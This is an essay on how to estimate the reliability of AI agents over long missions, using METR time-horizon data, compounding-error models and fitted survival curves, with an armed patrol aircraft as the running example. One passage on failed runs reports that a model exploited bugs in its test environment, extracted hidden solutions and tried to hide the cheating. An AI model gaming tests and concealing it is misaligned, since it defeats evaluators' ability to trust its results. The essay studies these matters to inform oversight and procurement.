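The split still matters to a buyer. If the agent had an even chance on every task, a second attempt would often work after a failure. When a third of the tasks are beyond the agent, retrying one of them is mostly a waste of time. But a designer may be able to predict failures that occur on particular kinds of task. If the agent in the patrol aircraft failed on every contact without a radio signal and on almost nothing else, the owner could send those contacts to a person. The horizon alone doesn't show whether such a pattern exists, because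 an agent whose failures were scattered at random could have the same curve.

### Typical tasks and random tasks

The differences between tasks led to a dispute about the 80 percent horizon. Moss (2026) claimed in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's figures overstated this horizon by roughly a factor of ten.

Moss reanalysed the data with item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. In his version, a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a human, plus a random amount, so some one-hour tasks are much harder than others. "80 percent success on one-hour tasks" can then mean that the agent has an 80 percent chance on a task of average difficulty for its length (the typical version) or on a randomly chosen one-hour task (the marginal version).

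An agent's average success rate on tasks of a given length can differ from its success rate on those of medium difficulty. Suppose that one-hour tasks are easy, medium or hard in equal numbers, and that the agent's odds of success are 4 to 1 on medium tasks, 20 times better on easy ones and 20 times worse on hard ones. Its success rates are then 80 percent on medium tasks, about 99 percent on easy ones and about 17 percent on hard ones, which average only 65 percent. The easy tasks can't make up for the hard ones because no success rate can exceed 100 percent. If the odds on medium tasks are 1 to 1 instead, the agent succeeds on 50 percent of medium tasks, about 95 percent of easy ones and about 5 percent of hard ones, and the average is also 50 percent.

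Raising the average success rate from 65 to 80 percent requires shorter tasks, and according to Moss, far shorter ones. For Opus 4.5, his typical 80 percent horizon was about 110 minutes and his marginal one about 5 minutes. He argued that the marginal horizon is what matters in practice, since a user can't choose only tasks of average difficulty. He believed METR was reporting something close to the typical horizon.

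METR replied in the comments on his post that its method is closer to the marginal version. The formula has no term for how hard a task is relative to others of its length. Runs on all the one-hour tasks go into the fit together, so the hard tasks lower and flatten the curve without any further correction. METR's 80 percent figure for Opus 4.5, by then 42 minutes, was well below Moss's typical horizon. Moss conceded that he had been wrong to call METR's figure typical, though he doubted that it was really marginal either.

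METR has the stronger case on this point. Nguyen and Fithian, who do not work for METR, also define a horizon by averaging over all tasks of a given length, and they treat METR's curve as a way to estimate that average. METR does not measure the typical horizon, so Moss's comparison of his own two horizons does not show that METR is off by a factor of ten.

The most likely explanation for the remaining gap between 42 minutes and 5 minutes is error in the human times. A statistician who works with METR pointed out in the same discussion that Moss had included tasks whose times were only estimates. If an expert guesses one hour for a task that takes five, it looks like an unusually difficult one-hour task. Moss's model then overestimates how much difficulty varies, which lowers the marginal horizon. The statistician had heard that, for some tasks with both an estimated and a measured time,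 only about 60 percent of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. His own model calculated horizons only from tasks that people had completed, and its 80 percent horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's.

Reasonable analyses of much the same runs have therefore put one model's marginal 80 percent horizon anywhere from 5 minutes to more than an hour. Moss accepted that the estimated times could explain the difference, and said that results at 80 percent depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions. The analyses differ this much at a success rate that most missile buyers would consider ordinary.

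Even an accurate marginal horizon would be an average over METR's tasks, not over the operational profile of a patrol aircraft.

### What a failed run contains

METR records each attempt at a task as a success or a failure. Some tasks are scored on a range, and for these METR sets a threshold based on human performance and counts any lower score as a failure. If the threshold for the trading program were the full thirtyfold improvement, METR would count an agent that made the program 29 times faster as a failure, the same result as for an agent that deleted it.

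For its original study, METR read 32 unsuccessful runs by o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, and sorted them by cause. The agent abandoned the task too early in 16 runs, reasoned or calculated incorrectly in 7, planned badly or chose the wrong tool in 6, and repeated actions that had already failed in 2. The remaining run fit none of these categories. The categories are useful for improving the agent but less useful for estimating harm, because the same fault can be harmless or fatal depending on when it occurs. An agent that gives up early on a patrol might fly home. If it gives up while checking whether a contact is a fishing boat, and the weapon's rules treat unidentified contacts as hostile, the result could be a wrongful engagement.

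Successful runs can also hide bad behaviour, because an automatic scorer checks the result and may miss how the agent got it. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for cheating, and then has to decide how to count it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. The model's 50 percent horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated those runs, and METR considered neither figure reliable. For a weapon's owner, the attempt to hide the cheating would be a more serious finding than either figure, but the horizon would not show it.

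## How success compounds over a long mission

The simplest way to get from the reliability of single steps to the reliability of a mission is to treat the mission as a chain that breaks if any link fails. The patrol calculation did this for 200 equally reliable decisions. If the steps differ, their success probabilities multiply:

mission success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If an agent has the same probability p of getting each step right, its chance of completing every step falls to s after about ln(s) / ln(p) steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and points out that small improvements in p make much longer runs possible. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 in a row, and one that gets 99.9 percent right has an even chance of completing 693. The run is ten times longer, but the agent's score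 on a single-step benchmark would rise by only 0.9 percentage points.

This product rule assumes that any error causes the mission to fail, that the agent stays as accurate at the end of the mission as it was at the start, and that errors at different steps are independent. Language-model agents violate all three assumptions to some degree, and depending on the violation, the rule can overestimate or underestimate the chance of mission success.

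### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the product rule to METR's time horizons. Suppose an agent has the same chance q of getting through each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of t minutes is then q^t. At the 50 percent horizon, T50, this chance is one half, so q must equal 0.5^(1/T50). Substituting that value gives the whole curve:

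S(t) = 0.5^(t/T50)

Here S(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task of length t. The hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next small stretch given no failure so far, is constant. T50 is therefore a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the task length squares the success probability, because 0.5^(2t/T50) equals S(t) × S(t). An agent that completes 90 percent of one-hour tasks should complete 81 percent of two-hour tasks and 66 percent of four-hour tasks.

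In this constant-hazard model, dividing the work into smaller tasks doesn't change the overall chance of success. If each of the 200 patrol decisions takes a skilled person one minute, the patrol is equivalent to a single 200-minute task. An agent with a 12-hour half-life would complete it about 82 percent of the time, provided radar contacts were as hard, minute for minute, as METR's software tasks. Most other curves give different success rates for one 200-minute task and 200 one-minute tasks.

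Ord took METR's charts of success against task length for six agents and drew an exponential curve over each. He judged that the exponential fitted about as well as METR's curve overall, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the exponential because it is simpler, with one adjustable quantity instead of two. He ran no formal statistical test and said that somebody should.

One rough check is the gap between the horizons at 50 and 80 percent. The constant-hazard model puts the 80 percent horizon at 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in Ord's data, this gives 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. For Claude Opus 4.6 it gives almost four hours, against METR's 1.5. METR's figure depends on the shape of METR's curve, but a gap that wide suggests that the exponential is too steep for newer agents. (Ord himself revised the model in 2026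 to let the hazard rate fall during a task, which the next section covers.)

Ord also argued that if success falls exponentially, tasks probably consist of many subtasks, failing any one of them fails the task, and agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. He called this indirect evidence, and it is rather weak because METR's scorers mostly check the finished work, so a mistake that the agent repairs does not affect the score. An agent that makes a hundred mistakes and repairs 99 of them could have the same success curve as an agent that makes one mistake and does not repair it.

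The people METR timed did not follow the exponential. They completed about half of the 90-minute tasks, so the model predicts roughly 6 percent success at 12 hours, but they managed more than 20 percent. Perhaps people are better at repairing their errors. But Ord notes that the same pattern would appear if each person had a constant hazard rate and some were more able than others, because the more able people would account for most of the successes on long tasks. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could flatten an agent's curve in the same way.

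### Repairing errors

Repair is easy to add to the product rule. If the agent makes an error at each step with probability e, and notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they matter, the chance of completing n steps becomes

(1 − e × (1 − r))^n

For an agent that makes an error in 1 percent of its decisions on the 200-decision patrol, the effect is large:

| Share of errors repaired | Patrols completed |
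|---|---|
| None | 13 percent |
| 50 percent | 37 percent |
| 90 percent | 82 percent |
| 95 percent | 90 percent |

Repairing nine in ten errors improves the chance of mission success exactly as much as making a tenth as many. However, agents can't be relied on to notice their errors, so the buyer can't count on this improvement.

Agents often don't catch their own mistakes. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 office jobs, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and compared the final records with the correct ones. They examined almost 80,000 failed runs. In 81 percent of these, the agent had changed the records and then finished normally, as though the job were done, so it had no reason to go back and look for mistakes. In 43 percent, the records contained unwanted changes.

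Having the agent check its own work can lower its success rate, because a check can spoil a correct decision as well as repair a wrong one. If checking repairs a fraction r of errors and spoils a fraction f of correct decisions, the error rate per step changes from e to e × (1 − r) + (1 − e) × f. Suppose the agent with the 1 percent error rate checks every decision, repairing 90 percent of its errors and spoiling 1 percent of its correct decisions. Its error rate rises slightly, to 1.09 percent, and it completes 11 percent of patrols instead of 13. At that repair rate, checking helps only if it spoils fewer than about one correct decision in 110.

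*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-task agents, cites a well-known finding that models which correct their reasoning without outside feedback do not reliably become more accurate and can become less so. It also describes the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which self-correction is especially bad at fixing. If so, r could fall as agents improve. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck a running total at every turn, some did better at first but then ran out of room for text, and others made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

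Repeating each step and taking the most common answer can work better. If an agent is wrong 1 percent of the time, the majority of three independent tries is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time, which would raise patrol completion from 13 to 94 percent. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports that this kind of repetition made a model reliable over the 196 dependent tool calls it used to compute an MD5 hash, a standard digital fingerprint. But Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only marginally on their task. Several copies of one model may all make the same mistake, as discussed in a later section.

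When an agent controls a weapon, correcting a targeting error counts as a repair only if it happens before the agent fires. If the agent mistakes a fishing boat for a patrol boat at noon and corrects the error at 12:05, no harm is done unless it fired in between. The same agent can therefore have a high r for navigation errors and a much lower r for wrongful engagements. A buyer who measures only how often the agent eventually recovers could badly overestimate its safety.

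### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model stays accurate over a long task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave it a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet after 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of having made no errors. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, its chance would have stayed above 50 percent until turn 69.

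Accuracy might have dropped because the conversation was getting longer, or because the model could see its own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, but smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone caused part of their drop. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even for the largest models, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

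Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem. Qwen3 models in this mode were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. In a separate test, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80 percent success, while Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one per 10,000 additions, but adding numbers is much easier than identifying boats.

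Later work suggests that written reasoning does not completely solve the problem. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that leaving failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10 to 20 percent. The new answers tended to repeat the structure of the old errors. Neither outside feedback nor a successful self-check by the model removed the effect. A failed attempt may do more harm than a wrong total because it contains a whole line of reasoning to copy. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also altered models' earlier text and found that both its errors and its length made later statements less accurate.

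The evidence from realistic agent tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and estimated that self-conditioning was the likely pattern in about 20 percent of failures on a benchmark of general assistant tasks, 33 percent on a shopping benchmark and 48 percent on a simulated household benchmark. They admit that judging which steps in these runs were wrong is subjective.

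Self-conditioning matters only on missions that can continue after an error. Suppose the patrol agent is wrong once in 1,000 decisions until its first error, and once in 20 after that. It still flies 82 percent of patrols without a mistake, the same as without self-conditioning, so an owner who counts only flawless patrols would miss the change. But the average number of errors per patrol rises from 0.2 to 1.1, and patrols with at least one error average about six. If a fixed share of errors ends in a wrongful engagement, the dangerous failure rate is more than five times as high.

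*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested how long a single error lasts. A small model, Qwen3-8B without written reasoning, processed 400 records one at a time and numbered each of them. Without interference, it made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps. Serval then secretly added ten to one of the numbers, and in all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong value. When he placed a reminder of the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. A separate program that tracks fuel, position and cleared contacts and repeats them to the agent could be an inexpensive safeguard. The repeated text has to be useful, though, because a block of irrelevant text before each record made the numbering fail in every run.

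The model also had to recognise records it had seen before, which is closer to what a patrol involves. Its error rate on this task rose about sixfold after step 200. Most of the added errors were new records that the model reported as old ones. This happened once in 3,860 new records before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterwards. An agent on patrol that mistook a new contact for a boat it had already identified could make a serious mistake, and a test that stopped after the first hundred contacts would probably not detect this problem. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, made recognition errors less often.

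*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten models with freely available parameters on 396 ordinary agent tasks to look for compounding errors. It concludes that success falls faster than the product rule predicts. Qwen3 30B, for example, completed 76 percent of short tasks. If long tasks are treated as four times the length of short ones, the product rule predicts that the model would complete 33 percent of them, but it completed 22 percent.

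The factor of four is doubtful because the short tasks take a person up to five minutes and the long ones take 30 minutes to two hours, which makes a long task at least six times as long. With a factor of six, the prediction is 19 percent and the discrepancy disappears. The strongest models did far better than the product rule predicts. DeepSeek V3 completed 93 percent of short tasks and 80 percent of those that take two hours or more, for which the rule predicts at most 17 percent. Another model, GLM-4.5 Air, failed before finishing the first subtask in 1 percent of its runs on short tasks and 25 percent on the longest. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign that errors accumulate, but the result would fit at least as well if longer tasks were harder from the start.

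### Ten attempts and ten tasks

Assuming independence is most problematic when the only available figure is an average. Suppose a third of tasks always succeed, a third never do and a third succeed half the time, roughly as METR found for GPT-5 on tasks of similar length. The average success rate is then 50 percent.

If someone picks one task at random and the agent attempts it ten times, the chance that all ten attempts succeed is

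1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.33

If each attempt is instead a new task picked at random, it has a 50% chance of success, and the chance of ten successes is 0.5^10, or about 0.001. The two probabilities differ by a factor of about 340, even though the agent and its average score are the same. The first number applies to a drone that repeats one delivery ten times, and the second applies to a drone that runs ten unrelated errands.

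Suppose an agent always succeeds at one kind of task, never succeeds at a second, and succeeds half the time at a third, for an average of 50 percent. If a mission requires one task of each kind, multiplying the average gives 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, but the actual chance of success is 1 × 0 × 0.5, which is zero. An adversary who knows which tasks the agent can't do will try to make sure every mission includes one.

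Researchers measure repeated success with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. (A different measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is of little use when only one attempt is possible.) Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service jobs. According to Khanal and colleagues, GPT-4o completed 61 percent of the benchmark's retail jobs on a single attempt but only 25 percent on all eight attempts. If every job had been equally difficult, the second figure would have been 0.61^8, or 2 percent.

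The more recent results from Li and colleagues are more extreme. They ran each of their 507 jobs 20 times:

| Model | One attempt | All 20 attempts | If all jobs were equally hard | Jobs always passed | Jobs never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 1 in 3,500 | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 1 in 4,900 | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 1 in 48,000 | 231 | 147 |
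| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 1 in 67,000 | 68 | 31 |

Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same score on one attempt, but Astra is far more consistent. It gave the same result 20 times out of 20 on about three-quarters of the jobs, whereas Kimi-K3 did so on a fifth. A buyer with one repetitive job should generally prefer Astra, after checking that the job isn't among the 147 it never passed. For 20 different jobs picked at random, both agents are hopeless. (Even 20 passes out of 20 don't show that a job is safe.)

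The pattern varies by benchmark and type of task. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on retail jobs fell from 81.6 percent on one attempt to 56.1 percent on all four. The product rule gives 44 percent, so most of the model's failures were closer to chance errors than to jobs it could never do. In one category of analytical task in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), however, 11 of 13 agents never got every decision right in all three attempts, and retrying does very little to fix failures like these.

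### Missions the product rule misjudges

When errors are rare, dependence between steps can make the product rule much too pessimistic, but only slightly too optimistic. Suppose each of the patrol's 200 decisions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. At worst, no patrol has more than one error, and 200 × 0.001, or 20 percent, of patrols are affected. At best, each patrol gets either all 200 decisions wrong or none, and only 0.1 percent are affected. The share of flawless patrols is therefore between 80 and 99.9 percent. The product rule gives 82 percent, near the bottom of that range.

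Fog could cluster errors in this way even if it didn't cause all of them. If the agent makes one error in 10,000 decisions on clear days and one in 20 on foggy days, and one day in five is foggy, its average error rate is about 1 percent. The product rule then predicts that 13 percent of patrols will be flawless, but the true figure is 78 percent, nearly all of them on clear days. The owner could ground the aircraft in fog and lose very few flawless patrols.

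The same reasoning supports the earlier method of dividing a limit on dangerous failures by the number of exposures. If each decision on the patrol has no more than a five in a billion chance of causing a wrongful engagement, the chance for the whole patrol is at most one in a million, however the errors are related. If errors bunch together, the true chance may be lower, but the expected number of wrongful engagements stays the same, as in the Patriot example, so an owner with a large fleet shouldn't relax the limit because of bunching.

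The rule is also too pessimistic for missions that leave time to notice and undo mistakes. An aircraft photographing a coastline, for example, can usually fly back for a picture it missed. The rule is less pessimistic for a two-minute interception, which leaves hardly any time to correct mistakes.

The compounded estimate becomes seriously optimistic when it uses an error rate that is too low for the mission. This can happen if testers measure accuracy on separate decisions with a clean history, and the agent then flies for six hours with its earlier mistakes still in its context. It can also happen if the mission contains harder decisions than the test did. Accumulated mistakes are a particular problem for missions in which the agent builds up a picture of its surroundings over several hours. Sinha and colleagues found that letting a model see only its most recent turns reduced self-conditioning,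 and *LEAD* (2026) likewise reports that isolating steps from one another keeps long tasks stable. But an agent that forgets what it saw in the second hour of a patrol may misjudge a boat in the fifth. For such missions, testers have to run whole patrols, because the error rate on separate decisions doesn't measure how much accuracy the agent loses over time.

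## What fitted curves predict at 99 percent and beyond

Measuring reliability by flying whole patrols is expensive, so a buyer may want to start from METR's curve instead. The curve gives a horizon for any success rate, including 99 or 99.9999 percent, but other curves fit the same runs about as well and give very different horizons when the required success rate is 99 percent or more.

### Three formulas

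Each of these curves converts the 50 percent horizon, T50, into the task length at which the agent succeeds with some other probability q:

| Curve | Horizon at success rate q |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard | T50 × (ln q / ln 0.5) |
| Weibull | T50 × (ln q / ln 0.5)^(1/k) |
| Log-logistic | T50 × ((1 − q) / q)^(1/β) |

The first row is Ord's half-life model, solved for task length. The Weibull curve, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of machine parts, adds a shape parameter k. If k is 1, the formula reduces to Ord's. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls throughout the task, and if k is above 1, it rises, as it does for a part that wears out. The last row is METR's curve, with slope β. Its hazard rate also falls throughout the task if β is 1 or less.

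When failures are rare, the chance of failing a task of length t is roughly (t/T50)^β on the log-logistic curve and 0.69 × (t/T50)^k on the Weibull. Each extra nine of reliability therefore divides the horizon by 10^(1/β) or 10^(1/k). On the Weibull, this factor is 10 under constant hazard (k = 1) and 100 when k is 0.5. Predictions at high reliability depend almost entirely on this exponent, which is hard to estimate from an agent's results on medium-length tasks.

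### From twelve hours to a microsecond

For example, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 1.5 hours. The log-logistic curve passes through both points if β is 0.67, and the Weibull curve does if k is 0.55. The constant-hazard curve has no other parameter to adjust once T50 is fixed, so it misses the 80 percent point.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic | Weibull |
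|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 h | 12 h | 12 h |
| 80% | 3.9 h | 1.5 h | 1.5 h |
| 90% | 1.8 h | 27 min | 23 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 44 s | 18 s |
| 99.9% | 62 s | 1.4 s | 0.27 s |
| 99.9999% | 62 milliseconds | 43 microseconds | 0.8 microseconds |

The log-logistic and Weibull curves are almost the same at 90 percent, but they differ by a factor of 2.4 at 99 percent and by a factor of about 50 at 99.9999 percent.

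The bottom row's figure of 43 microseconds describes the formulas rather than the agent. Nobody could check it, because no task takes a skilled person so little time. The shortest tasks in METR's suite take a person about a second, and most people need around a fifth of a second just to press a button when a light comes on.

It makes more sense to fix the task length and ask for the success rate. Suppose again that each of the 200 patrol decisions takes a skilled person one minute and is as hard as a one-minute task of METR's. The three curves then give these results:

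| | Constant hazard | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 10,000 one-minute decisions | 10 | 123 | 190 |
| Flawless patrols, as 200 independent decisions | 82% | 8% | 2% |
| Flawless patrols, as a single 200-minute task | 82% | 70% | 71% |

The mission requirement allowed about 5 errors in 10,000 decisions, so the agent fails it on all three curves. The last two rows matter more, because they show that an owner who uses METR's curve and isn't sure whether a patrol is one long task or 200 short ones could expect anything from 8 to 70 percent of patrols to go well. The constant-hazard curve gives the same prediction either way, but it doesn't fit both horizons.

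### Hamilton's reanalysis

Gus Hamilton (2026) compared the Weibull and log-logistic curves on METR's data in January, in a blog post about Peto's paradox. The paradox is that whales get cancer far less often than their number of cells would suggest, probably because large animals evolved better ways of correcting errors. Hamilton asked whether AI agents show something similar, with the hazard rate falling as a task goes on.

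He treated each task as a lifetime, measured in human working time, and each failure as a death. He then fitted both curves to each model's results and compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises adjustable parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so the comparison depends only on fit. The Weibull fit better for seven language models and the log-logistic for another seven. A second analysis, which estimated all the models together, slightly favoured the log-logistic.

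In Hamilton's fits, k was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. He took this to mean that an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail, and that the effect is stronger in people. Better models had a lower hazard rate overall but not a lower k. He is cautious about this last result because the weakest models failed so early that their curves are hard to fit.

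The tie is unsurprising because the two curves nearly coincide between 20 and 80 percent success, where most of the informative results lie. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found similar agreement on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, where an exponential curve and METR's curve ranked models in much the same order and gave 50 percent horizons of similar size. The choice of curve therefore hardly matters for a 50 percent horizon, and a close fit in the middle is very weak evidence of which curve is right at 99 percent. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates near 0.01 percent would take well over ten thousand tasks.

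He still prefers the Weibull, partly because METR's curve makes errors on short tasks vanish too quickly, whereas real systems keep making occasional random mistakes. As tasks get shorter, though, the failure rate on both curves falls toward zero as a power of task length. If real agents have a minimum error rate, the Weibull is wrong too.

### Ord's revision and the twentyfold gap

Ord gave up the constant-hazard model in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because Hamilton's results showed that the Weibull shape parameter k was significantly below 1 for every AI model. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, because the Weibull includes his curve as a special case and can't fit worse. He now expects agents to do better than his old model predicted on tasks beyond their 50 percent horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

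Ord considers the Weibull curve slightly more plausible than METR's log-logistic curve before looking at any data. He reports that the Weibull's 99 percent horizon is only a twentieth as long, and concludes that such horizons are "deeply uncertain".

At 99 percent, the two curves in the worked example differ by a factor of 2.4, whereas Ord's ratio is 20. The example forces both curves through the same points at 50 and 80 percent. Ord's ratio compares curves fitted separately to all the runs, and these can cross 50 and 80 percent at different task lengths.

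If a Weibull and a log-logistic curve share the same 50 and 80 percent horizons, β is 1.22 times k, and their 99 percent horizons differ by a factor of e^(0.48/k). With a k of 0.6, that factor is 2.2. A factor of 20 would require a k of about 0.16, far lower than Hamilton found even for humans. So a gap that wide requires the curves to disagree somewhat at ordinary success rates too. For example, a Weibull with a k of 0.6 and a log-logistic curve with a β of 1.13 and the same 50 percent horizon would differ by a factor of 20 at 99 percent, but also by a factor of two at 80 percent.

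Hamilton mistakenly writes, in a single sentence, that the Weibull horizon is both 10 times and 100 times shorter at 99.9 percent. He probably meant 99 percent for the first figure, which would roughly match Ord's figure, though he could have meant 99.99 percent for the second. With the worked example's curves, the gap reaches a factor of 10 only at about 99.99 percent and a factor of 100 above 99.9999 percent. Anyone who needs the ratio for a particular agent should calculate it from that agent's fitted curves.

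Estimates of k for individual agents aren't very dependable either. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low, human-like k, because its 80 percent horizon was so short compared with its 50 percent one, but Hamilton's estimate put it close to the other models. This puzzled Ord, who suspected noise.

### Does the hazard really fall?

Ord's title is about what happens during a task, which METR's data don't measure. For example, METR never stops a six-hour task after two hours to check the agent's progress.

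Mixing easy and hard tasks can produce a falling curve of this kind. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 24 hours. The hazard rate is constant within each group. The agent completes 74 percent of one-hour tasks, so if all tasks were alike, it would complete 9 percent of eight-hour tasks. Instead it completes 40 percent, almost all of them easy ones. A Weibull curve fitted to these results would have a k below 1, although the agent never becomes more reliable during any task.

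Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any log-logistic curve with a β of 1 or less, and any Weibull curve with a k of 1 or less, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, or even a rising one. For METR's curve, β is at most 1 exactly when the 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. For Opus 4.6 it is an eighth, so the curve can't show whether the hazard rate falls during a task.

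Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the hazard rate is constant within each task. If it is, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task succeeds. If they both succeed more often than that, the hazard rate is probably rising. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs on METR's tasks, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. Independent runs with the fitted success rates would have done so in about 60 percent of sets.

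Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard rate for any model. For all five of the strongest models in METR's older dataset, the results pointed to a rising rate. In the newer dataset, the evidence for a rising rate depended on the human completion times, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually completed.

The test relies on assumptions that Zhao can't verify, such as that a long task behaves like a short task continued for longer. A rising hazard could also just mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. The paper is new and has a single author, who credits AI assistants with much of the mathematics and code, so other statisticians should check it. But Zhao argues simply and convincingly that a k below 1 doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

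This makes no difference to the 99 percent horizon, since a buyer who draws tasks at random from METR's mixture faces the same curve whatever produced it. It does matter for operating rules, because the owner of the patrol aircraft might argue that two hours without a mistake make the third hour safer, and so relax supervision. Hamilton's k doesn't support that argument, and the earlier evidence on self-conditioning and growing recognition errors suggests the third hour could be riskier.

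### A few failures on easy tasks

METR's curve-fitting method makes the tail even less certain. In March, METR (2026) published a study of how its modelling choices affect its results, using Opus 4.6 as the main example.

METR fits the curve that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. When an agent fails a task, the probability of the data falls by half if the curve gave the agent a 50 percent chance of success, and by a factor of a thousand if it gave a 99.9 percent chance. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50 percent horizon and lowers the 80 percent one.

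To see how strong the effect was, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve the agent's record, yet its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon rose to a little over 2 hours.

METR also tried to correct for errors in the human times. It added extra random error to them, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. In another version, it fitted a single slope for all agents instead of one for each. The 50 and 80 percent horizons below come from these fits. The last column shows the result of the log-logistic formula for each pair.

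| Version of the Opus 4.6 curve | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 12 h | 1 h 30 min | 44 s |
| METR's fit in March | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | 19 s |
| Same, corrected for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 71 s |
| One slope for all agents | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | 2 min |
| Success on every task under 15 minutes | 9 h | just over 2 h | about 4 min |

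All five are log-logistic curves for one agent, and four use its actual results. Their 80 percent horizons differ by less than a factor of two, but their 99 percent horizons differ by more than a factor of ten. Choosing between the Weibull and log-logistic formulas made less difference than this in the worked example.

METR checked how well each method predicted results on task families it had left out of the fit. The single slope did best, but several others, including the Weibull and METR's usual curve, did about as well. These results suggest that METR doesn't have enough data to estimate a separate slope for each agent, which is a problem because the slope determines the 99 percent horizon.

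METR also tried a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100 percent extremely slowly. Fitted through the worked example's 50 and 80 percent points, it gives a 99 percent horizon of about 6 × 10^-17 seconds. That number isn't credible, and METR doesn't list the Cauchy among the better predictors, but the curve does match the only two points that most readers of METR's charts see.

Another alternative is Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve, a spline that all agents share. Their second model also gives each task its own hidden difficulty and allows for similarities between related tasks and between repeated runs. On task families left out of the fit, both models beat METR's single-slope version on all 12 measures of accuracy.

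Most of the improvement came from agents with 50 percent horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. These horizons fall in the 2-to-30-minute range, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems. For the strongest agents, the old and new curves look nearly the same.

That is reassuring about 50 percent horizons but not about 99 percent ones. In the worked example, METR's formula predicts 89 percent success on 30-minute tasks and 98 percent on two-minute tasks. If tasks in this range are almost equally difficult, success should rise less than that as tasks get shorter, and the agent would need even shorter tasks to reach 99 percent. On the log-logistic curve, the 98 percent horizon is about two minutes and the 99 percent horizon is 44 seconds, so a one-point difference in success that would be hard to see on a chart changes the horizon almost threefold. Nguyen and Fithian tested specific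 horizons at the 50 and 80 percent levels, but not at 99 percent.

### Why METR publishes no 99 percent horizon

METR does not publish time horizons at 99 percent, although its formula could produce them. Its January note on the limitations of time horizons says that horizons at 99 percent or above "cannot be fit at all" without much larger and better benchmarks (METR, 2026). METR suggests about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths. The current suite has 228 tasks in total, with lengths from one second to more than 20 hours.

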